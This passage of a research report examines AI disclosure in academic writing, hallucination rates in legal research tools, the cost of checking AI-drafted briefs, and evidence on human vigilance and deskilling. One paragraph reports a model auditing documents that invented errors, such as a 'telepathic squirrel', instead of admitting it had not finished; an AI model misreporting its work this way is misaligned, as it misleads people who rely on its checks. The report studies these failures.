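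Disclosure doesn't always reduce trust. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) studied research summaries. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi's *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), it found that readers who saw no disclosure speculated about who had written a summary, while disclosure settled the question and made the text seem more trustworthy. Readers rated summaries written by a person and edited by a model as the clearest, and gave the lowest marks to those written entirely by a model.

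If disclosure is meant to make readers check the text, it should make them a little more sceptical, so a loss of trust also isn't necessarily a failure. But their scepticism seems poorly aimed, since Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduced trust even when AI had only proofread. This may be because readers take an "AI-generated" label to mean that nobody supervised the machine, as news research reviewed in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) suggests. In another study it reviews, listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust. The experiments described here measured trust, ratings, donations and willingness to act on advice. To learn whether disclosure works as a warning, researchers would need to plant errors in a text and count how many readers find with and without the notice.

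### How many authors disclose?

Very few researchers seem to disclose AI use in their journal articles. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about one in a thousand, disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43 percent by early 2025, but the study estimates that even then about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

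Journal policies made little visible difference. About 70 percent of the 5,114 journals in the wider study had an AI policy, usually requiring disclosure, but AI use grew just as quickly in journals without one. Two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, which is about what one would expect if policies had no effect. The comparison is rough because some journals publish far more papers than others and some of the policies were very new. He and Bu's method estimates AI use across groups of papers and can't tell whether AI polished a sentence or invented an argument. Many authors who didn't disclose AI use may therefore have done nothing that readers would need to know about.

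Other estimates of AI use are in a similar range. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found signs of it in up to 12 percent of papers from 2024, and evidence that some authors were trying to hide it. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2 percent of publications in *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal, by March 2025. Few had disclosed any AI use, though the journal has a disclosure policy. None of these estimates gives a figure for history.

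Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures of AI use in 64 percent of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and in 40 percent of those accepted by EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI, and EMNLP's submission checklist included a question about it. Computer scientists are also unusually comfortable with AI, so historians might not respond to a form the same way. But asking every author directly takes little effort and probably works better than a policy on a website.

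More disclosures don't necessarily mean more information. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlapping authorship didn't explain the repetition. The statement, which a detector classified as AI-generated, contained everything readers say they want in a disclosure, including a promise to take full responsibility.

### When silence pays

Suppose an author loses one unit of trust by disclosing AI use and three if someone else exposes it. Staying silent then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. If exposure loses ten units, that threshold falls to one in ten. Schilke and Reimann's finding that exposure damages trust more than disclosure therefore gives authors a reason to disclose only if they think exposure is fairly likely. Few can have thought so in early 2025, when about 40 authors appeared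 to have used AI for every one who disclosed it.

Disclosure then harms honest authors, some more than others. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that scholars who disclose help with translation may reveal to reviewers that English isn't their first language. Readers are also likely to check the wrong papers, looking harder at the work of a historian who carefully described the transcription than at that of one who pasted in a model's argument and didn't disclose it.

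Schilke and Reimann recommend strictly enforcing any compulsory rule so that it doesn't unfairly burden the people who comply. In their account for a general audience, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), they suggest AI detectors as one tool. But the detector used in the medical study flagged only 40 percent of the papers whose authors had acknowledged using a language model, though some of the rest may have contained very little AI text. Even before such tools became popular, it had flagged up to 2.2 percent of papers in a month.

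In a hypothetical journal with 1,000 articles, 100 of which contain AI text, a detector with those rates would catch 40 of the 100 and could also flag 20 of the other 900. Up to a third of the authors flagged would not have used AI, and 60 who had would go undetected.

### What happens when nearly everyone uses AI?

Disclosure may lose its stigma as AI use becomes normal. In their 2026 paper, Schilke and Reimann argue that a disclosure first strikes people as unusual, which leads them to question the person's commitment and sincerity. If AI use stops seeming unusual, people may not start to question either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research that gives this idea some support. It found the penalty where people believed that some texts were AI-written and others weren't, and that mix would disappear if everyone used AI.

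So far there is little sign of the change. Raj and colleagues found no decline in the penalty over the period of their experiments, although models improved rapidly, and Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, calls the future of the penalty an open question. Experience with AI may not reduce the penalty much either. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reviews studies in which people who understood AI well saw its use as practical, while others saw it as a sign of laziness or incompetence. But frequent users in Schilke and Reimann's experiments still trusted people less for disclosing it.

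If the stigma does fade because nearly everyone uses AI, a general notice will become harmless and useless at about the same time. Once 95 in 100 historians use AI, readers learn almost nothing from being told that one of them did. A declaration like Columbia's would then be more informative, but also more tempting to fake, since readers who can't recognise AI-written prose have to rely on the label.

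A statement of tool and task would still be informative if it covered the tasks that matter. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure was for different tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Translating a paper scored 3.31 and transcribing recordings 2.93, while editing for readability scored below 2.5. Respondents also thought disclosure was more necessary when the author had supervised the AI loosely. Yet 96.5 percent of the ICLR statements mentioned editing and 1.6 percent mentioned translation. Authors probably edit with AI far more often than they translate with it, so this doesn't prove that they are hiding anything, but most statements mention a use that the surveyed researchers thought rarely needed disclosing. History journals would need their own list of tasks, and transcribing and translating sources should be near the top because an error there changes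 the evidence.

The best reason to keep disclosure rules may be accountability, which doesn't depend on how readers react. An author who signs a specific statement can't later claim a misunderstanding if the statement turns out to be false. Even the authors who copied the ICLR statement promised to take responsibility for their papers. American courts increasingly ask for a similar promise, requiring signers to vouch for their citations whether or not they used AI. Disclosure can also protect authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that if someone is wrongly accused of breaking a journal's policy because of a detector's error, a statement made at submission is evidence of what they did.

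Accountability also doesn't require full disclosure to everyone. The translators at 84000 give their editors a record of scholarly prompts, and the public learns about AI use only where it is relevant. A history journal could similarly give readers a sentence about tools and tasks and give editors the full record. This would reduce the penalty for being honest about AI use, though editors and reviewers may share the public's prejudices. Editors would also have much more to read, since the record of a project with 5,000 letters could be a hundred times as long as the article.

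## How can an AI-assisted interpretation be checked, and what does checking cost?

Software can check with fairly little effort whether a source exists and whether a quotation is exact. It is less dependable at judging whether the source supports the claim, and people still have to decide whether a competent reader would accept the interpretation. A good disclosure helps readers find what to check, but someone still has to check it, which takes most of a working day for a legal brief with 40 citations.

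### What a full check covers

Suppose the student in the library example hires a lawyer, who asks a model for a brief arguing that the reading room must be free. Before filing it, the lawyer needs to answer five questions.

| Question | What software can do | What needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Search a database for it | Decide what a failed search means when the database has gaps |
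| Is the quotation exact? | Compare it with the source letter by letter | Look at the original when the digital text may be wrong |
| Does the source support the claim? | Flag likely mismatches | Read the passage in context and find out whether it still has force |
| What contrary material is missing? | Suggest laws, cases or documents that may matter | Decide which of them do, and think of places the search didn't cover |
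| Would a competent reader accept the interpretation? | Offer rival readings | Judge between them |

A failed search doesn't prove that a source is fabricated. Canada has a free national database of judgments, and one Canadian court said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". Liu and colleagues point out that American courts can't assume a simple search is enough, because free databases are incomplete and commercial ones may charge up to $100 a query. Their test of AI citation checkers included 132 genuine citations that couldn't be found in the main free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 percent of them, and GPT-5 25 percent.

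False alarms were common in the rest of the test too. GPT-5 found 84 percent of the planted errors, but 59 percent of the passages it flagged contained none. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding agent, was wrong in only 24 percent of its flags but missed 37 percent of the errors. Half of the excerpts from real briefs contained a planted error. Most briefs presumably have fewer errors, so a larger share of the flags would be false. The checkers also found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made before language models were in use.

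The excerpts had a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. Length can greatly affect how many errors a model finds. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted errors in 60 documents and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 50 percent when given one document at a time, 60 percent in small batches and 2.8 percent in large ones. Instead of reporting that it hadn't finished, it invented errors, such as a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the documents. A lawyer who pastes in a whole brief and asks for the mistakes may therefore get a much worse check than one who submits the citations one at a time.

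A simple program can check exact quotation better than a person can. One of the misquotations that Liu and colleagues planted changed "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". A reader checking the meaning will see nothing wrong, but a letter-by-letter comparison will catch the change. For historians, the digital text may also be wrong, so a quotation can match it exactly and still misquote the original document. An editor of the letters of Presidents Taylor and Fillmore reports in American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026) that Gemini 3 misread "Vetos" as "Votes" in a sentence about presidents rejecting bills.

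Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from commercial research tools. Westlaw's AI tool described the Supreme Court's ruling on collateral for a fraudulent loan as the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI presented a California case on car searches as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it as support. Both tools named real cases, so a lawyer would have had to read them to notice the mistakes.

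Omissions are hard to find because the checker has to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is present, as *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical notes, observes. Software can help find them. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend over six months compiling a comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used that comparison to mark AI tools' answers to 1,647 yes-or-no questions. A specialised tool called STARA appeared to be right 83 percent of the time, but many of its apparent mistakes were real provisions that the government's lawyers had missed, such as self-employment schemes in five states. After the researchers corrected the answer key, STARA scored 92 percent.

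Westlaw's survey tool scored 58 percent and the one in Lexis+ AI scored 64. The researchers corrected the answer key only for STARA, which some of them had helped to develop, so the three scores aren't strictly comparable. Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the provisions in the government's survey. Westlaw's tool found 91 percent, but half of its positive answers were wrong. Westlaw's errors are less harmful for someone worried about omissions, because a lawyer can discard a false lead but can't consider a law that never appeared. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) addresses similar errors in summaries of witness testimony, using software that points out possible omissions and unsupported claims to a human checker.

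No database can settle whether a reading is acceptable, for example one in which "residents" includes students who live in the town only during term. Even with written criteria, experts disagree about easier questions, such as whether an answer is accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. When Magesh and colleagues had another expert score 48 of the AI tools' answers without seeing the original scores, the two sets of scores agreed 85 percent of the time. That is good agreement for legal work, but the verdict on about one answer in seven depended on who checked it.

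### How much is there to catch?

The best-known error rates come from the same study, which tested three research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, between March and May 2024. The tools used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Magesh and colleagues prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so nobody could accuse them of picking the ones the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on place or date, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers scored every answer by hand.

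The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions. GPT-4, working without a legal database, did so on 43 percent, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Their figures therefore include misreadings of real cases, although people often quote them as rates of fabrication. LexisNexis was using a much narrower definition when it advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which did lead to real documents.

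These results are now dated. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study doesn't cover Lexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, which both came out in 2025. Newer products haven't ended the problem. In April 2026, an appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific (2026), which carried the same article. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The paper also cites a public tracker of AI hallucinations in court, where 1,264 of the 2,203 entries were from 2026, so the annual number was still rising.

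More recent tests are more favourable to the tools. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), law firms contributed 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Three legal products and ChatGPT scored 78 to 81 percent for accuracy in July 2025. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 71 percent, according to a vendor's press release on Business Wire.

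The lawyers may have scored lower partly because they tend to write short answers, which lost marks for missing elements. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and some that had entered Vals AI's earlier study stayed out of this one. At least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Still, the comparison is a reminder that unaided research contains errors too. A fair assessment of an AI-assisted brief would compare the mistakes left after checking with those the lawyer would have made alone.

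### A brief with forty citations

Even if each citation has a low chance of being bad, a document with many citations can have a high chance of containing at least one bad one. Suppose a brief has 40 citations, each with a 5 percent chance of being bad, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are good is 0.95^40, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one bad citation is about 87 percent. With a 1 percent error rate, the chance of at least one bad citation is still about 33 percent.

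These rates are realistic. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks and counted citations to cases that didn't exist or had a different name. Such citations made up about 25 percent of the total for early models and 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version, but 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At the mid-2024 rate, 39 percent of briefs with 40 citations would contain at least one such error, and at the GPT-5.1 rate 93 percent would, not counting misreadings.

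Real errors are not fully independent, since a model that misunderstands a legal doctrine may misuse several cases in the same way, but this may have little effect on how many answers contain an error. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight experimental research systems. On questions about European data protection law, one of the best, which used GPT-5, wrote about 18 claims per answer, and 1.5 percent of its claims were unsupported or wrong. If those errors were independent, about 24 percent of its answers would contain at least one, but the actual figure was 20 percent. In the worst system, nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported or wrong claim.

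Checking only a sample gives little protection. If two of the 40 citations are bad and the lawyer checks ten at random, the lawyer will miss both about 56 percent of the time. To get that below 5 percent, the lawyer would have to check 31. A sample is more useful as a warning, because one bad citation among the first ten is a good reason to check the other 30. Given these numbers, the American Bar Association's refusal to accept sampling for court filings makes sense.

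At ten minutes each, checking all 40 takes six hours and 40 minutes. Ten minutes is enough to open a case and read the relevant passage, but not to search for contrary cases that the brief leaves out.

### When AI still saves time

Suppose the brief would take 20 hours to research and write by hand, including reading the cases. With AI, the lawyer spends an hour giving instructions and reading the draft, 400 minutes checking citations, and an hour replacing each of two bad ones. That takes nine hours and 40 minutes, less than half the time. If the brief would have taken only nine hours by hand, the lawyer loses 40 minutes by using AI.

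Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that even with a perfect model, if people still check everything, the time they spend on instructions, waiting and checking limits how much faster the whole job can get. For the 20-hour brief, the limit is about 2.6 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, a test based on professional tasks, described models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo calculates from GDPval's figures that the time experts spend reviewing each output limits GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times. The GDPval paper puts the actual speedup at 1.12 to 1.39 times, once experts have also redone the work that failed.

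Skipping the check is the quickest way to save more time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected error does, and Lijo proposes reporting the level of harm at which the decision changes. For the brief, that threshold is the 400 minutes that checking takes divided by the number of bad citations it would find, assuming it finds them all.

| Bad citations | Expected number in 40 | Chance of at least one | Skipping the check pays only if each missed error costs less than |
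|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 87% | 200 minutes |
| 1% | 0.4 | 33% | 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 4% | 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours |

A fake citation that leads to a hearing, a fine and a referral to the bar could easily cost more than 17 hours of work. But many errors go unnoticed, and when one is caught, the opposing lawyer or a law clerk bears part of the cost. A lawyer who considers only the expected cost to the firm will therefore check too little, which is one argument for penalties.

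Lijo also models how long a sensible person would check. Let *q* be the chance that a draft contains a serious error, and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find one that is there. After *V* minutes of checking,

chance that the draft still contains an undetected error = *q* × e^(−*V*/κ)

Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while the chance that an error remains is above κ/(*c* − *R*), where *c* is the number of minutes lost if an error escapes and *R* is the number needed to repair one caught in time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, *c* is 600 and *R* is 10, so the checker should stop when the chance falls to 0.85 percent. That takes about 12 minutes if the AI's drafts are wrong 10 percent of the time, and about four if they are wrong 2 percent of the time. In both cases, 0.85 percent of the drafts go out with an error. Under this model, better AI makes the work faster but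 no more accurate, until errors become so rare that checking is no longer worth the time.

The conclusion depends on a formula that treats each extra minute of checking as equally likely to reveal a remaining error. That is plausible for a wrong figure in a table, but a lawyer who doesn't know that "resident" has another legal meaning won't discover it by looking at the brief for longer. The checker must also know how often the model errs, and finding that out takes a lot of work. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error, someone would have to check 352 of them and find no errors.

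Overestimating a model's accuracy can lead a reviewer to check less and miss errors. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs, each containing nine figures, that another AI had drafted from company filings. When the reviewer's instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer figures per brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. The reviewer was an AI with explicit costs to weigh, so this doesn't measure how people behave, but experiments with people suggest a similar effect.

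### Using disagreement between models to direct attention

Editors of historical documents often do more checking than lawyers do. For the Taylor and Fillmore letters, at least two people check each manuscript, for a total of at least four readings. The editor would use Gemini for the first draft but keep every later reading, so AI would save little time. Other projects need less precision. Computational History's *Reading for Structure* describes using a model to turn a 159-page plantation guest register from the 1930s into a table of names, dates and home towns. It argues that a mostly correct table is enough to study where visitors came from.

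The corrections still matter there. The American University article reports that a customised version of GPT-4o misread 36 percent of locations in what seems to be the same register. Someone mapping the visitors from the uncorrected table would have put over a third of them in the wrong place.

Mark Humphries, whose transcription tests showed how accurate Gemini 3 had become, describes a less laborious way to check its work in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, a post on his blog, Generative History. Gemini 3 Pro first transcribes the pages, then Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash independently transcribe the same images. Software highlights every word on which either of the other two models differs from Gemini 3 Pro, and a person checks only those words against the original image.

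Gemini 3 Pro got 139 of the test collection's 10,060 words wrong, not counting errors in capitalization and punctuation. The comparison produced 374 flags, so the reviewer had to look at only about 4 percent of the text. Of these flags, 106 marked real errors, or 76 percent of the 139. About seven flags in ten were false alarms, but each took only a few seconds to dismiss. After the corrections, 33 errors remained, or about one for every 300 words.

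Humphries previously asked one model to correct another's transcription. That worked with older models, but recent ones introduce about as many errors as they fix. Using disagreements between transcriptions only to show a person where to check avoids this problem, because no model changes the text.

The method can't catch a mistake that all the models make. In the 33 remaining errors, all three models had the same wrong text. About a third were modernised spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". Another third involved page numbers or damaged words, and the rest included three misread dates or numbers. Models trained on similar text tend to produce the same probable word, so their shared errors aren't random. One reader of the post found that no other model came close to Gemini on Polish handwriting, which left only two Gemini versions to compare.

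Comparing two models' outputs doesn't reveal the errors they share. Suppose each model gets 2 percent of words wrong, and half of those errors are identical. In a text of 10,000 words, each model makes 200 errors, 100 of which appear in both outputs. A person who settles every disagreement correctly will still miss those 100 errors, or 1 percent of the words. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on only about four words, and not always in the same way.

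Humphries suggests that comparing models' answers could work as a check in any field with well-structured tasks. It suits transcription, where the writer put one particular word on the page, better than interpretation. If three models all take "residents" to mean people with a permanent home in the town, their agreement may only reflect the readings that were common in their training data. It is poor evidence that the word's meaning is uncontested, and the lawyer gets no warning where one is most needed. If the models disagree, the comparison can show the lawyer that the word is contested, but all of their readings may be defensible.

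### How many errors do people catch?

Experiments with planted errors suggest that people can look at an error without recognising it, contrary to what all these calculations assume. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and rejected 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of the largest errors but only 29 percent of the smallest.

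*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with a more worrying result. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

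Reading a mammogram is like interpretive work in that the expert has to judge something ambiguous and can't look up the answer. The figures compare results with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done without any. But the size of the gap suggests that many of them followed the suggestion instead of relying on their own reading. A lawyer or translator who decides what a passage means before reading the model's version is partly protected against this but gives up much of the time that AI would save.

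People also check less when checking is hard work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which reviews research in medicine, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify independently. Looking up a case takes a minute, but finding out whether it supports an argument may take an hour. People are therefore most likely to defer to AI in the later steps of a check, where software also helps least.

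Better displays don't necessarily lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new review screen that set out a task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Do rarer errors make checkers less alert?

Lawyers checking AI drafts probably miss a larger share of the bad citations when bad citations are rare. Psychologists have long known that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this pattern among people labelling images. In one of its experiments, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10 percent of the images contained one. Bad citations are already rarer than that in many AI drafts. Lawyers may miss a smaller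 share than the labellers did, though, because labelling images is quick and repetitive, and a lawyer whose name is on the brief has stronger reasons to concentrate.

A less alert checker can cancel much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 5 to 1 percent, but the share of errors that the checker catches also falls, from 80 to 50 percent. The number of missed errors only halves, from ten per 1,000 citations to five, even though the model makes a fifth as many. If lawyers also file more than twice as many citations because drafting takes less work, courts will receive more errors than before.

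*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how organisations can control AI output, warns that verification can become more expensive when the output is highly accurate. It cites a theoretical model by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI improves. A supervisor who almost never finds an error has little to show for checking carefully and is unlikely to face consequences for carelessness.

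Adding checkers helps only if an organisation combines their judgments sensibly. In the image experiments, pooling several people's answers usually reduced the number of missed targets, but not when targets were rare. Majority voting explains why. If three people each miss 60 percent of errors independently, at least two of them will miss the same error 65 percent of the time, so a majority vote misses more errors than a single checker does. All three will miss it only 22 percent of the time. A journal or law firm with several reviewers should therefore investigate any doubt that even one of them raises.

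Finding an error seems to restore alertness, at least for a while. One person interviewed for Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said an AI system's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. This is weak evidence that bad experiences cause people to check, since students who check more will also find more fabrications.

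Seeing an AI make a mistake may make people more alert only briefly. In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people supervised an AI coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a silent defect that the automatic tests didn't reveal. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They resolved a silent defect half of the time when it came right after a visible failure, but only 9 percent of the time when one correct task came in between. The study was small and concerned programming, but a lawyer checking a brief runs a similar risk, because after finding one fake case they may be less careful again a few citations later.

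## Does relying on AI weaken the skill that checking needs?

Relying on AI can weaken the skill needed to check its output, and the risk seems greatest for beginners who let a model do the work they are supposed to be learning. The evidence on experienced professionals is mixed. Most of the research comes from medicine, programming and schools. A trial with law students found a benefit, although its designers had expected harm.

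Losing a skill is worse than losing concentration, because a warning can make an inattentive lawyer look again but won't help someone who can't recognise a misreading.

### Three kinds of deskilling

Suppose a model wrongly applies the library deed's clause about lending fees to the reading room. A senior lawyer who would once have noticed the mistake may miss it after years of accepting models' readings. A trainee may miss it because they have never had to work out what a clause covers. Another lawyer may catch such mistakes with a model's help but catch fewer alone than if they had never used one.

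| Effect | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Experts lose a skill | Tests without AI before and after months of use, compared with similar experts who didn't use it | Experts saying that they feel less sharp |
| Novices never acquire it | A trial that gives AI to randomly chosen trainees, then tests everyone without it on new work months later | Better coursework from trainees who had AI |
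| People do better with the tool but worse without it | A comparison of AI users' unaided work with that of people who never had the tool | A drop in performance when the tool goes away |

If a lawyer finds nine out of ten errors with a model and seven without it, the drop doesn't prove that using AI weakened the lawyer's skill. The lawyer may always have found seven alone. But the difference can still mislead a supervisor. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with AI available and then without it. Those who had used the AI scored higher in the first round than in the second. A partner who judges an associate by AI-assisted memos could likewise overestimate how well the associate works alone.

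*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar problem in a pilot study. Students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the pilot could not isolate AI's effect.

### Do experts lose their skills?

The best-known evidence that relying on AI weakens skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel through a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen, on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.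 They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below the unaided rate before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that exposure to AI had lowered the doctors' unaided performance. But busier clinics or different patients could have lowered the rate both with and without AI, although the researchers adjusted for patients' age and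 sex.

Nineteen doctors is also a small group. The five women among them account for about two thirds of the fall, and the 14 men showed no statistically significant change.

*Augmentation or erosion?* identified this as the only direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found none. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the trial doesn't rule out deskilling, because its margin of error also allows for a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

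Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. They tested doctors after AI was no longer available, while the Polish doctors still had it on some days. The Polish doctors may have relaxed because they were used to having help, and might have recovered once that help stopped entirely. If so, a lawyer who usually has a model check briefs would be most at risk on the occasional brief they check alone.

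Evidence from office workers is weaker. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of its use. Workers who were more confident in AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in themselves reported more. According to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), the workers thought critically mainly to ensure the quality of their work, for instance by checking AI output against other sources.

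404 Media reported in a headline that AI makes human cognition "atrophied and unprepared", a phrase taken from a paper's argument about automation. According to the paper, if machines do the routine work and leave people the exceptions, people get less practice at the judgment they need for the hardest cases. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test people's thinking before or after they started using AI. Bell and Rogers have the same worry about young lawyers who no longer summarise and draft.

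### Do novices fail to learn?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas. The researchers chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code. The AI group scored 17 percent lower on the quiz, which the researchers equate with two grade points, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

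How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Programmers who handed over the whole task averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while those who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Those who let the AI write the code and then worked to understand it did best, averaging 86 percent. But the study had only 26 AI users split among six patterns of use, so each group was tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

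*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 1,222 participants. Some had an AI assistant for a series of problems, then lost it without warning. They then did significantly worse, in reading comprehension as well as arithmetic, than people who had never had the assistant. In the better controlled of two experiments with fractions, they solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the others. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints scored 76 percent.

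These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget how to subtract fractions. The results therefore reflect missed practice, and perhaps lost patience, more than the loss of an established skill.

Longer studies also give some cause for concern. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who took it up may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

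The same paper describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues that is closer to checking, because participants had to judge claims. They did better with AI's help, but four weeks of practice with it apparently didn't teach them to check alone. Their accuracy before receiving help didn't measurably improve, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using AI fell from week to week.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people who had used AI on a business problem did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and less educated participants did slightly better. But the questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same problem, so they didn't test whether anyone had gained a lasting skill.

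### How far do these results apply to reading texts?

A doctor doing a colonoscopy searches a moving image and may not get a second chance to see a growth they missed. Someone interpreting a text can reread a clause as often as necessary, so a lapse in attention should do less harm. The Polish result is therefore a better guide to how people behave when they expect help than to how fast a lawyer might lose skill at reading statutes.

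Programming is a closer comparison. A programmer checking AI-written code, like a lawyer checking an AI-written brief, has to understand a set of rules and find mistakes in work that looks competent. But faulty code often fails when someone runs it, and Shen and Tamkin say the unaided group learned more because its members met and fixed errors. A misread deed produces no error message, so a trainee who works on it alone may repeat the same mistake for years. Unaided practice therefore probably teaches interpretation only if somebody corrects the trainee's mistakes.

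### The trial with law students

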